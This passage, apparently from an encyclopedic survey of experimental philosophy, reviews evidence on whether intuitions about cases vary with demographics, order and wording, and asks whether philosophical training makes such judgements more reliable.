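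Their Gettier comparison included only 136 people, which might have been too few to detect a small difference. Machery and colleagues' 2017 study removes most of that doubt, because it compared more than 2,000 men and women and found no difference in their judgements about Paul. Men and women seem to differ over some moral cases, however. A meta-analysis covering 6,100 people found that men are more willing than women to approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

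Age had at most a modest effect in the 2017 study. Older participants were slightly less likely to deny that Paul knew, and only when asked the contrasting question. To illustrate the effect's size, Machery and colleagues say that if 80% of 18-year-olds denied it, about two thirds of 78-year-olds would. An earlier reported effect of age on judgements about the driver and the barn fronts did not replicate.

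Temperament made more difference. To illustrate this in the same way, if 80% of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, only about 60% of the most conscientious would. People who did well on a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers were also more likely to give the philosophers' verdict. Careful thinkers might be expected to judge such a case better, but Machery and colleagues admit that they cannot explain the connection with conscientiousness. They conclude, as in Machery's argument from dogmatism, that we should suspend judgement. But most people in both groups would agree that Paul does not know, and the correlation, which nobody predicted or can explain, should be replicated before philosophers give up a verdict because of it.

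### The same record, read two ways

By 2019 Knobe had concluded that the early studies had misled philosophers. He cited 30 studies, with 12,696 participants, in which patterns of judgement were much the same across cultures or in young children, and called the results "downright shocking". He suggested that some of these patterns might be innate. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) develops the case at length. In it he says he had expected the opposite and has no idea why judgements are so stable.

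Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences between groups, only a handful of which appear in papers he had cited. The studies cover judgements about morality, knowledge, reference, free will and other topics. They had more than 40 million participants in total, but nearly all of these took part in one online survey about self-driving cars. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

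Stich and Machery also reply that all the failed replications Knobe mentioned concerned results from just two papers, the one from 2001 and Buckwalter and Stich's paper on gender. Both papers openly challenged the way philosophers work, so other researchers were eager to check them. They say nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe relied on.

This is a fair point about Knobe's evidence, but Stich and Machery's own list has a similar weakness. They collected only studies that report differences, so the list cannot show how often researchers look for a difference and find none. It also does not give the size of the differences, and in a large study even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people in each of two groups, for example, a difference between 51% and 50% would be significant. Stich and Machery also count personality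 and thinking style as demographic features, whereas Knobe meant features such as culture, gender and age.

Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, accepts that the differences on their list are real. He says he claimed only that a surprising pattern found in one group usually turns up in others too, not that groups answer identically. He thinks many of the studies on the list support this claim.

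One of his examples is an effect he discovered. In the original story, the head of a company starts a project only to make money, knowing that it will also affect the environment, which he does not care about. If the project harms the environment, most Americans say he harmed it intentionally. If it helps the environment, most say he did not help it intentionally. Erin Robbins and colleagues tested versions of this story in several cultures. In some Pacific societies, where they had replaced the company head with a High Chief, the pattern reversed.

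The researchers suspected that this large apparent disagreement about what it is to do something intentionally arose because people in Samoa and Vanuatu were showing respect for chiefs. When they ran the study there again with a commoner in the chief's place, participants were much less inclined to say that he had helped intentionally. The researchers concluded that people in these cultures probably share the same basic idea of intentional action.

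Knobe's reading of this study is persuasive, but it is only partly reassuring for philosophers who argue from cases. Different people gave different answers to the original story, and it took a second experiment to find out why. Someone who had consulted only her own reaction would not have known that her attitude to people in authority was affecting her verdict.

Stich and Machery also worry that Knobe's view may lead researchers to believe that judgements are the same everywhere and stop looking for differences, while philosophers go on treating the views of educated Westerners as the views of humanity. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they describe the Geography of Philosophy Project, a research programme they belong to that aims to prevent this. It studies how people think about knowledge, understanding and wisdom around the world, in small-scale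 societies as well as industrial ones. Such research could go further than either list, because most existing studies translate a Western philosopher's story and ask how other people respond to it.

### Free will in 21 places

Data from a study of free will by Ivar Hannikainen, Machery, Stich and others best show what divides the two sides. They surveyed 5,268 people in 21 places on four continents. Some participants read about a deterministic universe, in which every event, including every human decision, follows inevitably from earlier events, and were asked whether a person in that universe could have free will. Philosophers who say yes are *compatibilists*, and those who say no are *incompatibilists*.

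Knobe reanalysed the answers and found that 47% of participants sided with the compatibilists and 53% with the incompatibilists, and that the split was about the same in every region. He had thought the problem of free will might puzzle only people brought up in certain cultures, but people seem to divide over it in the same way wherever they live.

But the study also supports Stich and Machery. Other participants read about a man who did something of his own accord but could not have avoided it, because someone was ready to force him. In most regions people judged this man quite differently from the person in the deterministic universe, but in Asia the gap was substantially smaller. Knobe agrees that this is a genuine cultural difference.

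So the two sides can agree about every number in the study. Stich and Machery ask whether culture makes any difference to people's judgements, while Knobe asks whether people in other cultures find the same things puzzling. The answer to both questions is yes, and much of their disagreement is about which finding to emphasise.

As Knobe himself says, neither fact shows whether people are good at judging free will. If the question has one right answer, at least 47% of the participants got it wrong, and that would be true even if every region had split in the same proportions.

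### Divided groups or divided people

Weinberg pointed out to Knobe that an even split cannot be stable in every respect. Some factor must lead half of the participants to say yes and the other half to say no. If it is not culture, it is one that researchers have not yet identified, and judgements will vary with it. Knobe agrees, and accepts that his earlier account of stability was mistaken.

Knobe (2026) now has a different account. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, he proposes that when people split over a long-running philosophical question, most of them feel pulled both ways. Those who say yes and those who say no would then have the same pair of conflicting intuitions and differ only in which one they finally go with. If so, people in a sense share their intuitions even when half of them give one answer and half give the other.

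Knobe's main example is a town that bans people from making music at home after midnight if they live within 50 feet of anyone else. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written but done nothing it was meant to prevent. Knobe reports that he felt drawn both to saying that she violated the rule and to saying that she didn't.

Knobe looked at a study by Brian Flanagan and colleagues to find out whether other people are like him. Each participant judged four cases. In two of them someone broke the wording of a rule but not its purpose, and in the other two someone violated the purpose but not the wording. Most participants followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others. This rules out a population divided into people who consistently follow the wording and people who consistently follow the purpose, but it does not show that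 anyone felt torn about a single case. As Knobe notes, someone might have one clear reaction to each case and favour the wording about two times in three.

Better evidence comes from studies that let people express both reactions. Oisín Deery and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with separate statements about free will. According to some statements, deciding on the basis of your own values is enough to make a decision "up to you". According to others, you must also have had the final say about what those values were. Most participants agreed with both kinds. But some people tend to agree with whatever is on a questionnaire, which would produce the same result.

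It would not explain the responses to the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle in which an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, someone builds a second ship from the old planks, and the question is which ship is the original. When David Rose and colleagues made people in 22 countries choose, usually a majority chose the repaired ship and a large minority chose the other. Vilius Dranseika later added the options "both" and "neither", and most of his participants chose "both". One of them wrote, "I completely get both sides". That is fairly direct evidence of ambivalence, although a person can see the sense in an answer without being at all inclined to accept it.

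The hypothesis also suggests a new explanation of differences between groups. People in Poland and Lithuania are more likely than people elsewhere to judge by the wording of a rule. Perhaps they have the same two intuitions as everyone else but settle the conflict differently. When Hannikainen and colleagues offered participants money for giving the same answer as another participant, more of them judged by the wording, presumably because that answer is easier to coordinate on. The offer probably did not change their intuitions about the cases, so it seems to have changed how they settled the conflict. Knobe would similarly say that men and women differ over sacrificing one person to save several because they respond differently to a conflict that both feel.

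Knobe rates the evidence as moderate and expects exceptions. In one study, people with less education were more likely to say that if two people's brains were swapped, their obligations would stay with their bodies. They may have known less about what brains do and so never had the competing intuition. He also restricts the hypothesis to questions that have long divided philosophers, so it does not cover the Gettier case, on which most philosophers agree.

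If Knobe is right about the questions his hypothesis does cover, the percentages in many surveys matter less than both sides have assumed. A philosopher who has thought about free will for years need not worry that most participants disagree with her, because they began with the same two intuitions as she did and spent only a few seconds choosing between them. But the hypothesis also makes it harder to refute a theory by appealing to such a case, because a philosopher who is honest about her own reactions will have to report an intuition that supports the theory as well as the one that counts against it. Knobe thinks the conflict can still be useful, because it shows that there is a real problem to solve and sometimes suggests that both answers are true in different senses. Participants who read about the singing woman, or someone like her, tend to agree both that she broke the rule in a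 narrow sense and that she did not truly break it.

It remains unclear what makes a person who is torn between two answers choose one over the other. She may have found a good reason for her choice. But people who are torn are also easily swayed, and even something irrelevant, such as the story she read a moment earlier, might have decided her answer.

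## Whether judgements shift with order and wording

### The Truetemp experiments

Keith Lehrer used the story of Mr. Truetemp and his secret implant to argue that a reliable process is not enough for knowledge. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested whether readers' verdicts on this case depend on what they have just read.

In their version, a falling rock hits a man called Charles and rewires his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right. He is unaware of the change. A few weeks later he believes that his room is 71 degrees, and it is. Students rated the claim that Charles knows this from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some judged Charles first. Others had just read about Karen, a chemistry professor who has learned from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas, and who clearly knows it. A third group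 had just read about Dave, who sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. The feeling is right about half the time, and this time the coin does land heads.

The average rating was 2.8 when Charles came first, 2.4 after Karen and 3.2 after Dave. Charles apparently seems like a guesser after Karen and an expert after Dave. Swain and colleagues noted that Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge just before he introduces Truetemp, and suggested that he might have unintentionally influenced his readers.

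Knobe points out that the statistical evidence was weak. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the order had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below .05. The two comparisons with the Charles-first group had p-values of .043 and .054, and results this close to the threshold often fail to replicate. Knobe says he believed the finding anyway because it fitted so well with other research of the time.

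Jennifer Cole Wright found a similar pattern in 2010, using a yes-or-no question. But Adrian Ziółkowski then repeated the original experiment once in Polish and twice in English, and *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports no effect of order in any of the three. In 2023 he and his colleagues published three larger experiments whose methods and predictions they had registered in advance. The table gives average ratings for the five-point scale and the percentage who said "knows" for the yes-or-no question.

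| Experiment | Nothing before | After clear knowledge | After clear non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, 2008 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Repeated in 2023 with 1,626 people | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first experiment, 2010 | not reported | 40% | 55% |
| Repeated in 2023 with 740 people | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment, 2010 | not reported | 57% | 84% |
| Repeated in 2023 with 555 people | 61% | 65% | 68% |

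The order hardly mattered in the first of the new experiments. Reading about Karen lowered the average by 0.14 points, which was barely significant. Reading about Dave also lowered it slightly, when it should have raised it. The third experiment used Lehrer's own story of the device almost word for word, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss. Of the participants who read about Dave first, 57% said that Charles knows, compared with 39% of those who read only about Charles. If order had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Yet reading about Karen first again made no real difference. Reading first about a driver who sees a real barn among fake ones raised the figure to 52%, whereas in Wright's study the figure was lowest after that story, at 26%.

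Ziółkowski's team lean towards treating the second result as a fluke. They may be right, but their first two experiments used the same stories about Charles, Karen and Dave and differed mainly in how people had to answer. Someone unsure about Charles can choose the middle of a five-point scale, but a yes-or-no question makes her take a side, and a story she has just read might then sway her answer.

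The replications give little support to Lehrer's verdict that Charles does not know. In the largest one, the average participant leaned towards saying that he does, whatever came before the story. When nothing came before it, 39% attributed knowledge to Charles in the version where a rock hits him, and 61% did in the version where he has the device. Which version participants read therefore seems to have mattered more than the order. The comparison is rough, though, because the figures come from separate experiments and only readers of the device version are told that the process is reliable.

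### Surroundings and moods

Many of the studies that made Swain's result believable were about *priming*, in which researchers change something irrelevant, such as the temperature of the room or the song in the background, and see whether it affects people's next judgement. Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments*, concludes that such manipulations usually have very little effect.

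Philosophers were most interested in the examples involving disgust. In one study, people watched a film scene in which a man falls into a toilet. Those who could wash their hands afterwards made noticeably different moral judgements from those who could not. In another, people who drank something bitter judged wrongdoing much more harshly than people who drank something sweet.

Psychologists often measure such effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The hand-washing effect was 0.85 in the original study and 0.01 when other researchers repeated it. The bitter drink had an effect of 1.22 among 57 people, but almost no effect, and in the opposite direction, among 1,137 people. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies of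 disgust and found an average effect of 0.11, which vanished once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The critics should therefore stop citing studies of moods and smells. But people who are easily disgusted in general do judge some actions differently, so the failures to find an effect in those studies do not show that emotion is irrelevant to moral judgement. Knobe suspects that emotions may shape a person's views over years, even if five minutes of disgust does not.

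### Trolleys in the wrong order

One order effect that has survived repeated testing involves two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the side-track case, someone can pull a switch to send the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants found it acceptable to pull the switch if they read that case first, but 78% did if they had just read the footbridge case.

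The influence runs mostly one way. Reading about the side track first has little or no effect on judgements about the footbridge, and Knobe stresses how few other cases behave like the side-track case. To explain the influence, Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann suggest that readers of the side-track case can concentrate on the five people who are saved and give little thought to the one who dies. The footbridge case does not allow this, because the man's death is what saves the five. Someone who reads the footbridge case first has just thought about his death, and so notices the corresponding death on the side track.

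Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which an agent saves three people by pushing them out of the trolley's way, and the push leads to someone else's death. People generally find this acceptable too. But here the same action causes both the rescue and the death, so a reader cannot consider one without the other. The explanation therefore predicts that reading about the footbridge first will make no difference, and Wiegmann and Waldmann found none.

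If they are right, the people who judged the switch more harshly had noticed something morally relevant. Those people may still have judged it wrongly, by giving the death too much weight, but the order effect looks less like random interference than it first did.

### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from a 1981 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

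Both groups faced the same choice. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about deaths. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and to accept it when they think about losses.

A defender can question whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, but she is less likely to take "400 people will die" to mean that at most 400 will. It would then be reasonable for her to like the programme more in the first wording. The defender has to argue this example by example, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) accept in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, their review of research on positive and negative wording.

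A meta-analysis of 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants found an average effect of 0.50 when different people read the two versions. Small studies with weak results were suspiciously rare in the published record, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 60% agree in one wording and 40% in the other, while an effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%. The effect is robust but much smaller on average than the 50-point gap that made it famous.

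It is also less clear that the average applies to moral judgements in general. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of story, 207 came from the disease problem or a close variant. Effects were about as large in stories that did not involve deaths, and students were no more susceptible than other people. But the results provide little direct evidence about how wording affects judgements about lying or promises.

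### Paul's hospital and Wanda's clock

*Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) compares two hypothetical cases. In one, Paul believes that his wife is in hospital and is right only by luck. In the other, Wanda reads the right time from a station clock that stopped two days ago. Nearly all philosophers would say that neither of them knows.

In an experiment with 298 Americans, 76% said that Paul does not know, but only 35% said this about Wanda. This gap of 41 points on the plain question fell to 22 points on the contrasting question, which offers the answer that the person merely feels as if he or she knows. In another experiment, with 303 people, the gap was 31 points on the plain question and 11 points on the contrasting one.

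The first of these experiments also varied the order. Some participants first read about Emma, who admires a diamond necklace in a respectable shop, unaware that a dishonest employee has replaced the diamond with a fake. Her belief is justified but false. When participants read about Emma first, the share who denied that Paul or Wanda knows fell from 62% to 50%, and from 79% to 69% on the contrasting question. Reading first about a man who looks at a red table in good light had no effect. Machery and colleagues suggest that Emma's mistake makes readers think about truth, so they are more impressed that Paul's or Wanda's belief is true.

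Zachary Horne and colleagues have argued that order effects can be reasonable, because people may learn something from the first story. This may explain the order effects in trolley cases. Machery and colleagues answer that it is hard to see what people could learn from the story of Emma's necklace that would bear on the story of Wanda's clock, and they seem right. But the p-values for the two order effects were .041 and .046, about as close to the .05 threshold as those in the first Truetemp study, so someone should repeat the experiment before philosophers rely on it.

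The difference between Paul and Wanda is much more secure, but Hawke and Schoonen have reason to doubt that it is an effect of wording. Paul relies on what someone tells him and Wanda on what she sees. Machery and colleagues regard such details as irrelevant to knowledge. The details may well be irrelevant, but that is a claim about what knowledge requires, which a survey cannot establish.

Machery and colleagues conclude that philosophers should suspend judgement about whether people in Gettier cases know. The order effect is small, but together with the difference between the stories it can reverse the majority verdict. When Paul's story comes first, most people deny that he knows, but when Wanda's comes after Emma's, most say that she knows. This reversal is a good reason to stop using the stopped clock as an obvious counterexample to the old definition of knowledge, but a weaker reason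 to doubt the verdict on Paul, which most participants shared under both questions.

### How many moral judgements a frame changes

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the review of wording effects, has long argued that framing makes moral judgements too unreliable to trust without supporting argument. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that he never worked out how often framing changes a judgement. She counts changes in both order and wording as frames.

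In one of the studies Demaree-Cotton uses, a man lies about a defect in order to sell his car. Of the participants who first read the version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend. Of those who read the friend version first, 66% did. She infers that about 22% of people would have given the opposite verdict in the other order, and 78% the same one. She applied this calculation to the published studies of moral judgement that found an effect, and on average about 80% of people would have given the same verdict in either order.

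The shifts ranged from 4 points to 40. The largest came from a series of trolley cases with only 25 people in each order. Only 65% of participants thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when the person at the switch was "you", compared with 90% when it was "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is merely one of wording, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's.

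Sinnott-Armstrong has said that a belief is not justified if there is a 45% chance that it is false. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80% stability is comfortably better than this, and probably enough for a moral judgement to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it. She has no firm view, however, about where the line falls.

McDonald and colleagues object that one cannot tell from a difference between two groups how many individuals would change their minds. Suppose that 60% agree with one version and 40% with the other. It may be that 20 people in every 100 would switch from yes to no and nobody would switch the other way. But the result would be the same if 35 switched from yes to no and 15 from no to yes, and then half of the verdicts would depend on which version people see. The 20% difference is therefore the minimum share of people who would switch. In *Moral framing effects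 within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue for giving the same people both versions. Few researchers have done so.

A verdict can stay the same and be wrong both times, so even if 80% of verdicts are stable, fewer than 80% may be correct. But a 20-point shift by itself shows only that at least about 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

Demaree-Cotton herself raises two further worries. The first is that the studies do not show whether framing sways everyone a fifth of the time or the same fifth of people every time. The second is that several frames may act at once outside the laboratory. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. When she wrote, nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way.

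Her most useful point is that research outside ethics suggests framing has less influence, or none, when people hold strong views, when the matter affects them personally, or when something is extremely good or bad. So a change of wording probably wouldn't alter a person's belief that it is wrong to torture a child. The trolley studies fit this pattern only partly, because judgements about the footbridge case resist order effects even though they were almost evenly divided in the study by Lanteri and colleagues.

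This is better news for everyday morality than for the method of cases, which often relies on unfamiliar cases that are hard to judge. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of judgements in small ways. How serious the problem is depends on how a philosopher uses the verdict. A verdict that had a 20% chance of going the other way can still add to other evidence, but on its own it is a poor reason to abandon a theory.

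### Steady intuitions that contradict each other

Researchers used to treat priming and framing as signs of the same weakness, but Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, thinks they should now separate the two. When he considers the disease problem, he has three intuitions at once. The certain option seems right when the description mentions lives saved, the gamble seems right when it mentions deaths, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between the two descriptions. As with a visual illusion, all three intuitions stay firm even though he knows that they "cannot all be right".

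He compares this to the old problem of moral luck. A driver who hurts nobody seems to deserve little blame, and one who drives in exactly the same way but kills a child seems to deserve a lot. It also seems that luck alone cannot change what a person deserves. Philosophers discovered that conflict without any experiments, and they have long experience of working through such problems. (In "Conflicting Intuitions", Knobe describes people who feel pulled both ways by a single description; here each description may produce only one clear reaction.)

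This is partly a matter of definition. In his earlier survey, Knobe counted intuitions as unstable only if they changed while the question stayed the same, word for word. By that standard, no framing effect could show instability, because framing effects involve a change of wording. The critics care about whether the facts stay the same, and in the disease problem the facts are the same under both wordings.

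Knobe's account does help the defender in one way. If framing effects come from steady intuitions, a philosopher can look for them from the armchair by rewording her case and comparing her reactions. She can therefore sometimes detect a kind of error that Weinberg said people cannot detect. But at least one of the three intuitions is still false, however steady, and having all three does not show which to give up. Agreement between readers does not show this either, since Knobe cites evidence that framing effects appear in many different cultures. Someone who read only the version about lives saved would be confident in her answer, and most people who had read the same version would agree with her.

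## Whether philosophical training makes judgements more reliable

Most participants in the experiments on order and wording had no training in philosophy. Defenders of the method of cases often answer that experimenters asked the wrong people, because trained philosophers judge cases more reliably. This answer is called the *expertise defence*.

Those who think philosophical training makes judgements more reliable argue by analogy. Most people think that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, but mathematicians have shown that there are equally many by pairing every whole number with its double. Nobody distrusts mathematicians because untrained people get such questions wrong. Kirk Ludwig argued in 2007 that philosophers likewise need not worry about untrained people's judgements about their cases. Williamson compares philosophers with physicists, and philosophy students with law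 students, who learn to apply general concepts to hypothetical cases and to notice the details that matter.

Philosophers know more philosophy than other people, but Horvath points out that the defence depends on their skill at judging cases in their own field. This skill could take two forms. Philosophers' verdicts might be far better than other people's across the whole field, as a chess grandmaster's moves are far better than a beginner's. Or philosophers might only be less easily swayed by irrelevant things such as the order and wording of the cases. Williamson does not claim anything as dramatic as the first, and the second would be enough to answer many of the experiments.

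### The feedback objection

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that experience improves the judgement of chess players and weather forecasters but does little for stockbrokers and psychiatrists. The main difference seems to be feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, and she makes hundreds of predictions a year. A philosopher who judges that Mr. Truetemp does not know the temperature finds out only whether her colleagues agree. Weinberg and colleagues also find no good reason to believe that practice in thinking about hypothetical situations makes philosophers better judges of cases.

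The objection shows that philosophers cannot assume their verdicts improve with practice, though it doesn't show that they fail to improve. It is also weaker against arguments than against verdicts, because colleagues often point out an invalid inference, and the philosopher who drew it can then usually see the mistake. Training might therefore make people better at arguing without improving their first reactions to cases.

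### Philosophers and the trolley

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) found that the order of the cases shifted philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a second study, designed to give philosophers every chance to do better. They emailed members of American university departments and received answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, and 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

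Each participant read two cases. In the side-track case, pulling a switch saves five people and kills one. In the other case, someone saves the five either by pushing a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar or by pulling a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table gives the averages for philosophers and non-philosophers together.

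| Case | When read first | When read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

As in earlier studies, the order of the cases affected judgements about the switch case most. It also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. 24% of those who read the switch case first rated the two cases the same, compared with 45% of those who read the push case first.

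Philosophers' judgements were no more stable than the others', and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage. Among the specialists in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26% when the switch case came first to 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The larger shift among the specialists may be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them, but it gives the expertise defence no support.

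Participants then made two decisions modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first decision they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, compared with 83% and 43% of the other participants. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If one of the two options is better whatever the wording, at least about 44% of the philosophers chose the worse one.

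A defender might say, as some do about the original problem, that "200 people will be saved" suggests *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who know the literature on framing should have read the numbers as exact. They add that anyone who read the numbers as "at least" should have responded to the wording similarly in the second decision, but it had less influence there.

The experimenters made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They asked them to think of arguments on both sides and of how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. These participants took roughly twice as long as the others, but order and wording influenced them just as much.

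Familiarity did not help either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the principle most often used to explain them, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on these matters before the study, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was detectably steadier than the remaining philosophers. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest advantage, but the differences tended to favour the remaining philosophers. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still doubt that order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, but they have found no level of expertise at which the effects shrink.

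The second study did not replicate a 2012 finding about the *doctrine of double effect*. This doctrine holds that it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to kill someone as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why the push seems worse than the switch. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, and 46% if they had read the push case first. This suggested that the order of the cases had influenced philosophers' verdicts, and that they were adjusting their principles to fit those verdicts. In the second study the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

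The new study did find a related effect. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said it is morally better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no clear difference. The cases philosophers have just read may therefore influence some of the principles they endorse, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about their verdicts.

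### Mixed results for experts

Philosophers answer some questions differently from other people. Machery found that philosophers of language are more likely than similarly educated people to agree with Kripke about the Gödel case, while linguists who study conversation or the history of languages are less likely to. Both groups are experts on language, so the difference does not show that either judges the case better.

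Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, reported that philosophers and students were affected in opposite ways by whether a case was about themselves or someone else. They used a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will release the other nineteen if a visitor kills one. Among philosophers, 36% said that they would be morally obliged to shoot if they were the visitor, but only 9% said this about a visitor called Jim. Among students, the figures were 19% for themselves and 53% for Jim. If these results were sound, philosophical training would have replaced one bias with its opposite. But the experiment included only 62 philosophers, and later attempts to find the effect failed.

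One of those attempts was part of Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested for five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording made a significant difference to laypeople's answers but not to philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem, the wording made a significant difference to both groups' answers.

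Across all five stories, the biases influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a discussion of the results, Wiegmann accepted that the philosophers' advantage on the shark story would not be significant either after a correction for testing several effects at once, though he would bet that it is real. Even if it is, Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted from the armchair which biases philosophers would resist. A philosopher would therefore need experiments to find out where she has expertise before relying on it.

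In an earlier study of judgements about knowledge, the same two researchers found that experts in epistemology did better than laypeople in some respects. In a story about a little girl and a coin toss, about a third of laypeople agreed that she knew the outcome, but only 4% of the experts did. However, the experts tended to attribute knowledge in cases modelled on the driver who sees a real barn among convincing barn fronts, while most textbooks say that he does not know. Either the experts judged badly or the textbooks misreport what experts think, and both possibilities weaken a defence of textbook verdicts that appeals to expertise.

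Ludwig suggested that philosophers are more sensitive to the structure of concepts. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022) describes research by Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot that supports this, but also finds that philosophers' better command of concepts did not make their judgements more stable than laypeople's, or much more accurate.

### What students learn

All of these studies compare people at a single time, so they cannot show whether training caused a difference. People with unusual verdicts may be more likely to choose philosophy, or students who disagree with their teachers may give it up. For a study published in 2023, a team at the University of Warsaw therefore followed 226 students of philosophy and cognitive science through their degrees, asking them about ten well-known cases up to seven times over three and a half years. The team scored each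 answer from −5 to 5 according to which way the student answered and how confident they were.

At first, both groups mostly denied that the believer in a Gettier case knows. After one semester, the philosophy students denied it much more firmly, and their average score had moved by over two points relative to the cognitive science students'. In the case of the driver and the barn, the philosophy students at first tended to say that the driver knows, but a semester later they tended to say that he does not. The other students' answers hardly changed.

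The philosophy students had just discussed both cases at length in their epistemology course. The course did not cover Truetemp, and their verdicts on that case changed much less and not clearly towards the textbook answer. Their verdicts on the experience machine did not change after ethics classes. Students whose early verdicts disagreed with the textbook answers were no more likely to drop out, so selective dropout does not explain the changes. The Warsaw team concluded that students mostly adopt the standard verdicts on the cases they study, rather than acquiring a general skill at judging cases.

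This is a plausible reading, but the study does not rule out a more favourable one. A student who changes her mind about the barn may have learned a reason, for example that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. That reason does not obviously apply to Truetemp, whose thoughts about the temperature are reliably correct. Testing whether students had learned the reason or only the verdict would require a new story with the same structure, such as one about a genuine banknote among forgeries. The epistemologists who attributed knowledge in barn-like cases might have learned the verdict on barns without applying it to other objects, or they might have thought about the matter and rejected the textbook answer.

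The control group was also imperfect, because the cognitive scientists took some philosophy courses. The study ended soon after the first degree, so it cannot show what happens to people who spend twenty years in the subject.

### Verdicts and arguments

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, thinks that the surveys of philosophers in the 2012 study and the one by Tobia and colleagues tested the wrong thing. Moral philosophers have met the trolley problem many times, so they would naturally repeat the answers they reached years ago, which the order of the cases in a survey could not affect. When order does make a difference, Rini thinks we need to explain why. Some participants may have read too quickly to recognise the problem. Others may never have settled on an answer, or may know that they waver. In a separate survey that offered a range of answers, only 48% of philosophers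 simply accepted switching or not switching, and the rest chose answers such as "leaning toward" one of them.

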